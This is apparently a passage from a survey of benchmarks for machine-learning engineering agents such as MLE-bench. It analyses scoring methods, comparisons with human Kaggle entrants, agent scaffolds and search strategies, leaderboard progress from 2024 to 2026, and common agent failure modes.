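| 94.0% | 150 | bronze | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 93.9% | 225 | none | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 93.0% | 750 | none | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The median entry scores anywhere from 0 to 0.96, depending on the formula. The same predictions can therefore score 0.96 on one benchmark and 0.50 on another.

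### When pass/fail scoring hides differences

A medal is a pass/fail result, so it doesn't show how far a score was above or below the threshold. Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescoring published runs from several benchmarks. They grouped the top ten agents on each benchmark into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the tier above.

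Dong and colleagues' clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests on optimisation problems. Its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When they counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and the pass/fail score did not record by how much. Scoring the runs with the clipped log-ratio restored the three tiers.

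Raising the threshold helped distinguish only the newest models. When a pass required matching the contest winner, the recent top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the models from before 2026 scored zero on every problem. A threshold can separate agents only if their results fall on both sides of it, so a benchmark with a single threshold per task eventually stops distinguishing the best agents. A graded score on the same tasks distinguishes them for longer.

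Dong and colleagues also reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line. The tests for these tasks measure a quantity such as running time, compare it with a threshold and then discard it. Three models tied on pass rate. All of their runs passed a task to speed up a financial calculation, but Claude Opus 5 typically achieved a 10.9-fold speedup, while the other two achieved about 1.3-fold, the same as the reference solution. Each model had only three trials per task, so the results are better evidence of differences on particular tasks than of an overall ranking.

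Pass/fail medals still distinguish the top agents on MLE-bench. Using results from 27 agents, Dong and colleagues found that medals separated the top ten into four tiers, while their graded score separated them into only three. Only 10.8% of the runs scored above the gold-medal threshold, so a pass/fail score lost little information about differences among the best runs. They attribute the graded score's poorer result to the uneven distribution of Kaggle metrics, where a few tasks produce extreme values.

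Small differences in a raw metric can become large differences in score on the three MLE-bench tasks with crowded leaderboards, where the top and median human scores are almost the same. Suppose the median is 0.9800 and a gold medal requires 0.9810. An agent with 0.9830 gets the maximum linear score of 3, and an agent with 0.9799 gets 0, although the two models would be almost interchangeable in use. Medals also exaggerate the difference, because the first agent gets gold and the second gets no medal. Dong and colleagues suggest leaving out tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline.

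Partial credit can also make a ranking worse if the averaging method is poor. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark about making software faster, uses a harmonic mean as its official score, which a few very low results can drag down. The harmonic mean put all seven models in one tier, while counting how often each model matched the expert's speed separated them into four tiers.

Medals may become less informative as agents improve. On the Lite split, MLEvolve and PiEvolve already have the same medal rate, 80.3%. Three runs on each of 22 tasks make 66 attempts, so the rate can change only in steps of 1.5 points and exact ties are likely. Upgini, a data vendor, publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark's tabular tasks that ranks agents by a normalised score instead.

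### How fair is the comparison with people?

Kaggle's Grandmaster title requires five gold medals, and o1-preview averaged seven per pass through MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues mention this comparison but add that some of the competitions never gave medals, that the data and grading differ slightly from the originals, and that the agent often had newer technology than the human entrants.

An unusually large share of the agent o1-preview's medals were gold. It won gold on 9.4% of attempts, silver on 4.1% and bronze on 3.4%, so more than half of its medals were gold. Under Kaggle's rules, at most a quarter of the medals in a competition are gold, and in a competition with 1,500 teams, fewer than a tenth are. An agent slightly better than a typical entrant would win mostly bronze. o1-preview seems to have been far ahead of the field on a few tasks and well behind on most others. Newer technology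 or faults in the tasks could explain some of the lopsided wins.

A study of another agent, Agent K, suggests how much newer models contribute. In *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*, Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024) ran Agent K on 81 Kaggle competitions. It reached medal level in 29 of them, with nine golds, eight silvers and 12 bronzes. When they excluded every submission that relied on a model released after the competition's deadline, 19 of the 29 medals remained.

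About a third of the medals therefore depended on models that the human entrants could not have used. Hindsight may also have helped the agent win the remaining 19, because the language model that wrote the code had learned from years of later research. But an agent restricted to older models from the start might have won some of the ten lost medals in other ways. Grosnit and colleagues acknowledge the advantage and note that it does not affect comparisons with other agents tested under the same conditions.

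Chan and colleagues respond to the same concern by setting their complexity levels from a present-day engineer's viewpoint, but their medal thresholds are still based on the original entrants' scores.

The human scores on an MLE-bench leaderboard are also fixed. In a live competition, entrants see their rivals' public scores and keep improving until the deadline. The people on these leaderboards stopped competing years ago and cannot respond to an agent that overtakes them. Fixed scores are useful for measuring progress from one agent to the next, but a medal does not mean that the agent would win one against people competing now, many of whom would have AI tools of their own.

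Most MLE-bench tasks have a new test set, so the agent and the human entrants made predictions for different examples. Agent K submits its predictions to Kaggle, which scores them on the original test data. In that respect, its medals allow a more direct comparison with people than MLE-bench medals do.

Only eight of Agent K's 29 medals, four gold and four silver, came from competitions in which Kaggle gave medals. Kaggle awards them in its featured and research competitions, which attract the most committed entrants. The other 21 medals are for contests in which Kaggle offered none, such as one on house prices for students of a machine-learning course, which had 6,999 participants. Beating 90% of the entrants is easier in a contest like that than in one with a $65,000 prize.

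Grosnit and colleagues report the two kinds of competition separately and agree that entrants' commitment differs between them. MLE-bench applies the medal rules to all 75 tasks and combines both kinds in its medal rate, so a reader would need the results for individual tasks to see how many medals an agent won against committed entrants.

Grosnit and colleagues also calculated a skill rating for Agent K and for 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions. Agent K's rating was higher than about 82% of theirs and slightly above the median for Kaggle Masters, a title that fewer than 2% of users hold. Unlike a medal, the rating accounts for who else entered each competition, but it still counts an entry made with later technology the same as one made before the deadline.

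### The choice of tasks

Weco AI, which makes the AIDE scaffold, claimed in April 2024 that AIDE beat more than half of the human competitors in Kaggle data science competitions. Chan and colleagues found that with the best models of that time, AIDE would score above the median in MLE-bench only about 10% of the time. They conclude that MLE-bench's competitions are harder than the ones Weco AI used.

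Harder tasks are a plausible reason, but probably not the only one. Many attempts in MLE-bench failed to produce a valid prediction file. With the later GPT-4o model, AIDE produced a valid file in only 54.9% of attempts and scored above the median in 14.4%. About 26% of the valid files were therefore above the median. This is still well short of half, so failed attempts explain only part of the difference.

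The two figures may also measure different things. An agent that beats 48% of entrants in each of nine competitions and 90% in a tenth beats 52% on average, so its developers could say that it beats more than half of human competitors. Yet it scores above the median in only one of the ten. If Weco AI's figure is this kind of average, it could be consistent with a much lower share of tasks above the median.

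Agent K's 29 medals in 81 competitions amount to a medal rate of 36%, more than twice o1-preview's 16.9% on MLE-bench. But Grosnit and colleagues chose their own competitions, looking for high participation, and 55% of them use tabular data, so the two rates are weak evidence of which agent is better. To account for differences in difficulty, they estimate the strength of each competition's field from the average skill rating of the people who reached at least bronze level, and show how Agent K's medals are distributed across weaker and stronger fields.

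The choice of tasks can change the headline score even when the agent stays the same. In MLE-Dojo, Qiang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on four groups of tasks with the same scaffold and time limit. Its average human rank score was 62% on tasks from the Lite split, 43% on tabular data, 43% on images and 38% on text. A developer who reported only the Lite score could say that the model beats most human competitors, a claim that none of the other three scores would support.

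## How agents search for better predictions, and how far scores have risen

An MLE-bench agent may write and run hundreds of programs before it submits a prediction file. The best published medal rate rose from 17% to 76% between October 2024 and November 2026, as developers changed how scaffolds direct this search and the language models improved.

### AIDE, step by step

AIDE, the scaffold behind the best results at MLE-bench's launch, treats each task as a search through possible programs. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, call each program a solution. A solution is a single Python file that trains a model, measures its validation score and saves predictions for the test set. AIDE keeps its solutions in a tree, where each one hangs from the solution it modifies, and repeats this loop:

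1. Pick a solution to work on, or decide to start a new one.
2. Have the language model write a new program.
3. Run the program and read its validation score or error message.
4. Add the program and its result to the tree.

The loop ends when time runs out or, in Chan and colleagues' setup, after 500 solutions. AIDE then submits the predictions of the solution with the best validation score.

AIDE uses fixed rules, not the language model, to make the choice in step 1. It first prompts the model for a set number of independent drafts. If a solution crashes, AIDE gives the model the error and prompts it for a repair, up to a limited number of times. Otherwise it prompts the model to improve the solution with the best score so far, which is called greedy search. Each improvement must contain exactly one change, such as a different training method, so that the change's effect on the score can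 be measured.

Suppose AIDE makes three drafts for the cactus task. A small network trained from scratch scores 0.970 on the validation set, a pretrained network scores 0.991, and the third draft crashes because the images are the wrong size. AIDE repairs the third draft, which then scores 0.985. It returns to the pretrained network and adds mirrored copies of the photographs to the training data, which raises the score to 0.994. It then tries a larger network, which scores 0.993. AIDE records that result but starts its next improvement from the 0.994 solution.

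AIDE gives the language model a summary of earlier designs and scores, plus a short preview of the data, rather than the full history. This keeps the prompts fairly short even late in the run.

Older automated machine-learning tools also search, but only among models and settings their developers chose in advance. Jiang and colleagues compared AIDE with one such tool, H2O, on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data. AIDE, using GPT-4 Turbo, placed above 51% of human entrants on average, compared with 35% for H2O and 41% for a person working with ChatGPT. H2O had only ten minutes to search on each task, so the comparison probably understates what it can do.

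Weco AI's claim that AIDE beats more than half of human competitors appears to be based on that 51%, which is an average over 16 relatively simple tasks. On the company's full set of 63 competitions, the average was 48%, and AIDE scored above the median in 49% of them.

### Scaffolds that leave the plan to the model

MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds, which let the language model choose a tool at every turn, such as one for reading a file or running a command. The scaffold then adds the result to a record of everything so far. The model can react to each result, but the record can outgrow its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Chan and colleagues found that MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the context window.

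Both scaffolds also tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. Until it reaches its limit, AIDE keeps prompting the model for another program, so the model cannot choose to stop early.

With GPT-4o, AIDE's medal rate was about twice that of OpenHands and ten times that of MLAB. AIDE produced a valid prediction file in 54.9% of attempts, OpenHands in 52.0% and MLAB in 44.3%. About 16% of AIDE's valid files won a medal, compared with about 8% for OpenHands and 2% for MLAB. AIDE's advantage therefore came mostly from better predictions rather than more valid files.

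The size of the gap is less certain, because OpenAI's leaderboard lists the same three agents at 8.6%, 4.9% and 1.6%, which makes AIDE's score about five times MLAB's rather than ten. The experiment changed the whole scaffold at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from AIDE's persistence, its tree search or its Kaggle-specific prompts.

### Testing the parts of AIDE separately

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), mostly from Meta, studied which parts of AIDE matter. They distinguish the search policy, which picks the solution to work on, from the operators, which are editing steps such as drafting, debugging and improving. They built AIRA-dojo, a system that let them change one while keeping the other fixed. Their experiments used the Lite split, with 24 hours and one Nvidia H200 per task.

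Each solution's score came from five-fold cross-validation. The program divides the labelled data into five parts, trains five times, holding back a different part each time, and averages the five validation scores. This takes longer than using a single split, but the score depends less on which examples are held back.

Greedy search can get stuck improving a mediocre idea while a better one goes unexplored. One alternative is Monte Carlo tree search, which starts at the top of the tree and moves down by repeatedly choosing the branch with the highest value of

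Q(v) + c √(log N(u) / (N(v) + ε)).

Here Q(v) is the average score in the branch that starts at solution *v*, N(v) is the number of times the search has visited *v*, and N(u) is the number of visits to *v*'s parent, *u*. The constant *c* sets the size of the bonus for rarely visited branches, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the search has visited branch A 15 times, with an average score of 0.80, and branch B five times, with an average of 0.76. If *c* is 0.25, the formula gives A about 0.91 and B about 0.95, so the search tries B next despite its lower average.

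Toledo and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which keeps a population of solutions. Better solutions are more likely to become parents. The language model changes one parent or combines two, and the new solutions replace the weakest ones in the population.

Neither alternative helped when the agent kept AIDE's editing steps. Removing AIDE's summary of earlier attempts made almost no difference. The team then rewrote the editing steps, using new prompts to request simple solutions first and more complex ones later. When the model improves a solution, its prompt includes only the other attempts to improve that same solution, which encourages it to try something different. When it debugs, the prompt includes every earlier repair in the chain, so it is less likely to undo one.

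The new editing steps raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5% with the same greedy search and the same model, DeepSeek R1. Adding Monte Carlo tree search raised it to about 47%, but that further gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. The new prompts also called for longer reasoning and roughly doubled the amount of text the model wrote, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

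A larger gain came from moving AIDE to a different environment. AIDE with o1-preview had a published medal rate of 35.2% on the Lite split, and the same pairing reached 45.9% in AIRA-dojo. The AIRA-dojo runs used an H200, which is far more powerful than the A10 in the original experiment, and the team had also written its own version of AIDE and its own software environment. The result does not show which of these changes raised the score, but a new scaffold tested on better infrastructure could appear to beat AIDE by ten points without searching any better.

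### Working on one part of a program at a time

When AIDE improves a solution, the model rewrites the whole program and may jump from one part to another. MLE-STAR, from Google Cloud (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), instead has the agent find the part that matters most by running an ablation study, which removes or changes one part at a time and measures the effect. If removing the data preparation lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.84 and removing another part lowers it only to 0.89, the agent works on the data preparation. It tests four versions of that part, keeps the best one if it improves the score, and repeats the process for four rounds.

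MLE-STAR also starts differently, by searching the web for four suitable types of model and building its first solution from them. At the end, it combines two separately developed solutions. A later section discusses the question that the web search raises about borrowed solutions.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Lite split, AIDE won medals in 25.8% of attempts and MLE-STAR in 43.9%. The 18-point gap has a standard error of about eight points, so MLE-STAR is probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Without its final step, which combines solutions, MLE-STAR won medals in 37.9% of attempts. In that step, the language model devises a way to combine the solutions, but this got the same medal rate as averaging their predictions.

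The rest of the gain over AIDE comes from web search and targeted editing combined. In image classification, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a network design from 2015, while MLE-STAR mostly used newer designs, so at least part of its advantage came from starting with a better model. MLE-STAR reached 63.6% with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nam and colleagues compare that result with AIDE results from other language models, so this lead could come from either the scaffold or the language model.

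### Evolution across eight GPUs

An agent that waits for each training run to finish may test fewer than 20 solutions a day on a demanding task. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), the successor to AIRA-dojo, runs several searches at once, using eight workers that each have their own H200 GPU. As soon as a worker is free, the scaffold sends it an earlier solution to change or, 15% of the time, two solutions to combine.

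The scaffold ranks the *N* solutions by score and picks the one at rank *r* with a probability proportional to

(N − r + 1)^(1/T).

A low *T* favours the best solutions. The team used 0.2, so with ten solutions the scaffold would pick the best one 45% of the time, the second 27% and the third 15%. Because the formula uses ranks, it works equally well for a metric that runs from 0 to 1 and for an error in dollars.

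Each worker is a tool-using agent that can inspect the data, run a small test and fix its own errors before it returns a program. This is the approach that did poorly in MLAB and OpenHands, now used inside a larger search. The scaffold, rather than the workers, measures validation scores. It hides the labels of 20% of the training data, uses half of these examples to guide the search and saves the other half for choosing the final solution.

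The table shows the results after 24 hours when the team changed one feature at a time. The tests used 30 MLE-bench tasks, most of medium complexity, with three runs of each. The percentile is the average share of human entrants the agent beats, and its standard error is about three to four points in every row.

| Version | Percentile | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, Gemini 3 Pro | 71.8 | 57.8% |
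| Four GPUs | 71.2 | 55.6% |
| One GPU | 56.8 | 41.1% |
| Single prompts instead of tool-using workers | 68.6 | 52.2% |
| No evolution: every solution starts from nothing | 64.0 | 45.9% |
| Workers measure their own validation scores | 56.8 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 72.2% |

Reliable scoring helped as much as seven more GPUs. Evolution also seems to help, because eight GPUs without it scored about the same after 72 hours as one GPU with it. The benefit of tool-using workers is too small to be sure of. A newer version of the language model added almost ten points, more than evolution did.

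Much of the benefit of eight GPUs came from the larger total amount of computation. When the total was held at 24 GPU hours, eight GPUs running for three hours reached a percentile of 59.9, and one GPU running for 24 hours reached 56.8. The parallel search's lead grew with larger budgets, reaching 7.5 points at 144 GPU hours.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these results that predicts the percentile *P* from the number of workers *N* and the hours *t*:

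P = 100g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1).

With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives about 57 for one worker and 74 for eight after 24 hours, close to the measured values. It predicts that going from eight workers to 16 would add only about three points. The team then recalibrated it for Gemini 3.1 Pro with data from one and two workers, and its predictions for eight workers were typically off by 3.6 points. An equation like this can help compare agents that used different budgets, but it describes a single scaffold and may not hold for others.

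### Picking programs before running them

A language model can propose a program in minutes that then takes hours to run. Foster and colleagues added a selection step to AIRA-dojo in which a language model judges a knockout tournament among 15 proposals. This raised the average AIRS-Bench score from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small trial experiments before choosing.

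Every version used the same language model to write and judge proposals, with the same hardware and time limit, so the gain comes from the added selection step. Better selection has limited room to add more. When Foster and colleagues ran every proposal, without counting the extra time, and always continued with the one that had the best validation score, they reached 0.748.

### Remembering what worked on other tasks

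Most of the agents described so far begin every task from the same starting point, but some newer ones carry lessons from one task to the next. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) introduces HASTE, which saves useful techniques as a collection of skills. In a single pass through the Lite split with no saved skills, HASTE won medals on nine of the 22 tasks (40.9%). After building up its skills over a campaign of several phases, it won medals on 17 (77.3%).

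This effect is much larger than that of AIDE's memory, but AIDE summarizes earlier attempts at the same task, while HASTE's skills come from earlier work across tasks. The HASTE comparison is also between one pass and several phases, so additional attempts may explain part of the rise. A fairer test would build up the skills on other competitions and then give the agent one attempt at each Lite task.

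### The leaderboard from 2024 to 2026

The table tracks the top score on all 75 MLE-bench tasks but omits some intermediate records. The last two rows are entries whose developers disclosed that they had used test labels or scores.

| Date | Agent | Main language model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
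| July 2025 | Neo | undisclosed | 36 | 34.2% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek R1 | 12 | 36.4% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 64.4% |
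| *February 2026, test information used* | LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 62.7% |
| *February 2026, test information used* | Disarray | several | 24 | 77.8% |

OpenAI marks an entry only when its developers report using leaked test information. Other developers dispute whether some unmarked entries, including Famou-Agent, also used test scores. A later section examines this dispute.

Most of the progress since the autumn of 2025 came on harder tasks. In September 2025, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 won medals in 68% of attempts on the Lite split and 21% on medium-complexity tasks. By February 2026, MLEvolve had reached 80% on the Lite split and 58% on medium-complexity tasks.

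OpenAI paused new leaderboard submissions on April 24, 2026, so later results come from developers' own papers and posts. *ScienceFlow* reported 70.2% in August. In November, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reported 76.0%, the highest published result on all 75 tasks without disclosed use of test scores. The agent won 57 medals, 19 of them gold, and beat the human median on 84% of tasks. It led the next agent, AIBuildAI-2, by 5.3 points, or four tasks. It had 48 hours per task, twice the standard limit, and the result comes from a single run.

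Repeated attempts roughly doubled o1-preview's medal rate in 2024, but they now add little for at least one strong agent. *ScienceFlow* reports that Huawei's agent won at least one medal on 54 of the benchmark's 75 tasks (72.0%), only slightly more than its average for a single run. The agent seems to win medals on nearly the same tasks every time and to fail consistently on the other 21, so running it again is unlikely to help much.

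In May 2026, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reported an unofficial result in which the agent Orze won medals on 20 of 22 tasks in one run. The list of results leaves out the taxi-fare task, where Orze got no medal, and includes Spaceship Titanic, which is not in the Lite split. The developers blame the missing medal on a fault in the grader. On the official 22 tasks, Orze won 19 medals, or 86.4%.

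Another unmerged submission, from the company Dalpha, would have put its Cobra Agent at the top of the main leaderboard. In the discussion under BenMyoung's *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, other developers asked whether Dalpha's validation tool could have exposed test scores to the agent. The Dalpha team replied that the agent saw only whether a file was valid.

Cobra Agent's results also show that which agent leads can depend on the measure. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list it with a medal rate of 78.9% on the 30 tasks they used, ahead of 72.2% for their own agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. By average percentile, their agent leads by 81.5 to 72.7. *MLE-World* (2026) found a similar reversal on 17 tasks. AIDE won gold twice as often as a modified version called Fusion, but Fusion's average percentile was ten points higher, partly because it produced valid files in 96% of attempts, compared with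 78% for AIDE.

AI companies have also used the benchmark in their own model reports. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 used 30 of the benchmark's 75 tasks, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues took their 30 tasks from it. Only five of the 30 are low-complexity, compared with 22 of the 75, so scores on this subset are not comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

### Training the language model on these tasks

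All the scaffolds above use a language model without training it further. But in *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

They took their training tasks from MLE-Dojo and removed the 68 that overlap with MLE-bench, which left 134. This prevents Qwen3 from training directly on the tasks in its final test, though it may already have learned about those competitions from the internet.

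Because whole runs take so long, Cai and colleagues train the model on single steps. The model receives one situation, such as a program that has just crashed, and writes eight possible next versions. The system runs all eight and gives each a reward. Every result can become a starting point for later training, so the model can practice debugging the programs that failed.

The method builds on group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It compares each program's reward *r* with the average μ of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

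advantage = (r − μ) / σ.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four of the eight programs crash and get a reward of 0, while the other four get 0.8. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.4, so the successful programs have an advantage of 1 and the crashed ones have an advantage of −1. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from running them.

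To avoid such wasted runs, the system favours starting points with a high value of σ × (1 − μ). In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The value is zero when all eight programs fail or when all eight do equally well, so training concentrates on problems the model solves only some of the time.

The reward combines MLE-Dojo's human rank score with the share of the remaining distance to first place that the program closes. For instance, moving from a score of 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of that distance. Without the second part, the model would get little reward for improving a solution that was already good.

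Training took 400 steps with 64 programs each, or 25,600 programs in all. On the Lite split, with 12 hours per task, the model's medal rate rose from 27.3% to 51.5%, and the share of its attempts that produced a valid file rose from 85% to 100%. Each result is the average of three runs, and the gain is nearly four times its standard error.

Much of the improvement appeared early in each run. The trained model needed an average of 3.7 steps to produce its first valid file, compared with 18.5 before training. That first file won a medal 27.3% of the time, which matches the untrained model's rate after 12 hours.

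Cai and colleagues also tested simpler kinds of training. Imitating 14,000 successful steps gave a medal rate of 36.4%, and ordinary GRPO gave 34.9%. The full method's score fell to 45.5% without the reuse of intermediate results, and to 42.7% without the preference for informative starting points. These drops of six and nine points are weaker evidence than the overall gain, because results on the Lite split can vary by that much between runs.

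The model trained on drafting, debugging and improving, the same three operations its scaffold uses in the test. It may have become better at machine-learning engineering in general, or only at working within this particular loop. Testing the trained model in OpenHands or another general-purpose scaffold would help show which.

### What belongs to the model, the scaffold and the budget

Medal rates vary widely when only the language model changes. Cai and colleagues ran seven untrained models in the same scaffold, and medal rates on the Lite split ranged from 27.3% for the small Qwen3 to 60.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *MARS* (2026) tested AIRA-dojo with two Google models in one environment. On what appear to be the 15 high-complexity tasks, the medal rate was 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

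Results with the same language model can also differ widely. With 12 hours per task on the Lite split, Gemini 3 Pro won medals in 59.1% of attempts in the scaffold Cai and colleagues used and in 80.3% in MLEvolve. Different teams produced these results, so hardware and software may account for part of the 21-point gap. On all 75 tasks, leaderboard entries that mainly used Gemini 3 Pro and ran for 24 hours scored between 50.7% and 64.4%.

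The leaderboard offers a few rough comparisons over time. With o1-preview, switching from AIDE to R&D-Agent raised the medal rate from 17.1% to 22.4%. R&D-Agent then reached 30.2% with o3 and GPT-4.1, and 35.1% with GPT-5 in half the time, so newer models contributed more than switching scaffolds did. For Famou-Agent, changes to the agent contributed more than a newer model did. Its second version gained 16 points with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the move to Gemini 3 Pro added about five more. Developers may have changed other parts of their systems between entries, and the dispute over test scores makes the Famou-Agent figures less reliable.

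The effects of model, scaffold and hardware depend on each other. A model that does well in one scaffold may do worse in another. In AIRA-dojo, AIDE won more medals with o1-preview than with the newer o3. Extra hardware did not measurably improve GPT-4o's results in AIDE, but going from one GPU to eight added 15 percentile points for the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built. A ten-point gain from a new scaffold, measured with one model and one compute budget, may therefore not hold for others.

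To separate these influences, researchers would have to run several models in several scaffolds on identical machines, with more than one time limit. Toledo and colleagues came close by testing DeepSeek R1 and o3 in AIDE and in their own agents on the same hardware. The two models had similar medal rates overall, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a scaffold's benefit changes as models become much stronger. Repeating it with a weak and a strong model would cost more but would test this directly.

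## How agents fail

In 2024, agents often failed MLE-bench tasks because they finished without a file that the grader could score. Newer agents usually submit a valid file. When they miss a medal, the cause is more often their approach or the program they chose at the end.

### Missing and invalid files

Chan and colleagues recorded how many attempts ended with a prediction file and how many of those files were valid. The last column of the table gives the share that were valid.

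| Model and scaffold | Attempts with a file | Attempts with a valid file | Share of files that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 70.7% | 54.9% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 68.9% | 51.1% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 46.3% | 27.3% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 59.1% | 52.0% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, MLAB | 65.6% | 44.3% | 68% |

With AIDE, GPT-4o produced no file in 29% of its attempts, compared with less than 2% for o1-preview. The share of files that were valid differed less between the two models, so o1-preview's advantage came mostly from finishing the task more often. About one in six of o1-preview's files was still invalid. Agents could have found these faults with the validation server, but they did not always use it.

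*MARS* gives rates for later agents, on what appear to be the 15 high-complexity tasks.

| Agent | Main language model | Valid file | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.8% | 31.1% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 33.3% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| InternAgent | DeepSeek R1 | 88.9% | 24.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 20.0% |
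| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The best of these agents almost always submit a valid file, while o1-preview did so 82.8% of the time on the full set of tasks, which is probably easier. But fewer than a third of the valid files from AIRA-dojo with Gemini 3 Pro won a medal.

Missing runs, which count as failures on the leaderboard, may explain the two low rates at the bottom better than formatting problems do. Leeroo had valid files on the equivalent of six out of 15 tasks in every run, and every valid file won a medal. An agent that struggled with file formats would be unlikely to fail only on tasks where it would have missed a medal anyway.

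Format errors can also become more common as a model improves, because more of its runs get as far as submitting a file. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains language models on automatically generated research tasks, sorted failed runs on a benchmark called MLGym into six classes. Before training, the models mostly repeated ineffective edits until they reached their limits. After training, they escaped these loops and most often failed by submitting a file in the wrong format. The strongest commercial models also avoided the loops but often submitted valid files that scored below the baseline.

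Unusual prediction formats still lead to invalid submissions. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tests research agents on medical prediction, where some tasks require a survival curve for each patient or a row for each patient and hour. All 12 invalid submissions came from one agent, AI Scientist v2. Five had malformed survival columns, five had incorrect patient-hour rows and two had incorrect identifiers. The benchmark reports one average that counts invalid runs as zero and another that leaves them out, so readers can see how much these errors lower the average.

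Crashes during an agent's search are far more common than failed attempts, and most do little harm because the agent can try again. Of the 497,056 agent-written programs that *MLE-World* collected for tasks in the Lite split, 52.3% crashed and 7.0% ran out of time. On four medical-image tasks, only 2.3% to 11.6% of programs finished cleanly with a prediction file, compared with 38.6% on the 17 tasks that *MLE-World* kept. An agent that ran 50 programs, each with an independent 2.3% chance of working, would have about a 31% chance of ending with nothing to submit.

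### Stopping early and wasting resources

In 2024, MLAB and OpenHands often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes. GPT-5.5 also stopped early on 1GC-7RC, using only half of its allotted time on average, but it still had the best single run on four of the seven tasks. In those runs, it usually trained a few small models at once, combined them and ended the session when the combination did well. Kampa and colleagues think it was probably saving tokens. Nobody made it continue, so its results do not show how much the remaining time would have helped.

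On longer tasks, agents often keep improving their results in the second half of a run. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (September 2026) gives agents 24 hours for each of 29 research tasks. About 79% of runs with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 were still improving after 12 hours, as were about 76% of runs with Qwen and Grok models.

Agents can also lose an attempt by overloading the machine. Chan and colleagues saw agents in all three scaffolds run commands that filled the memory or the disk. The system then killed the process, and the attempt ended early. Large image datasets can easily cause this. At one byte per value, 100,000 colour images of 512 by 512 pixels take up about 79 GB. If a program converts them to 64-bit numbers, they take up about 629 GB, more than the 440 GB of memory in the standard machine.

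The agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run. An agent that starts a 30-hour training job in a 24-hour attempt may learn that the job is too long only when time runs out. In the same experiments, GPT-4o left a second GPU idle and MLAB filled its context window with long files. Chan and colleagues don't report how often any of these errors occurred.

Scaffolds can make such mistakes less likely. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) built a simple agent called Malena, in which a language model works in one long session with direct access to files and a command line. One tool shows the model how much time remains and how heavily it is using the hardware. Another lets it run several jobs in the background, read their output and cancel them. When the model ends its turn before time is up, the scaffold prompts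 it to continue.

### Staying with one approach

An agent can use all its time and still learn little if every program it tries is a variation on the same idea. In one run of a 1GC-7RC task, which involved predicting which molecules inhibit HIV, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus launched 36 training scripts that all used the same standard type of network. Across the benchmark, Qwen launched the most scripts and had the lowest overall score, while Claude Opus 4.7 launched the fewest and had the highest. Opus typically tried three to seven different designs, recognised when further changes brought little improvement, and then refined the best one. Kampa and colleagues conclude that the variety of experiments matters more than their number. With only seven agents, though, a difference in general ability could produce the same pattern.

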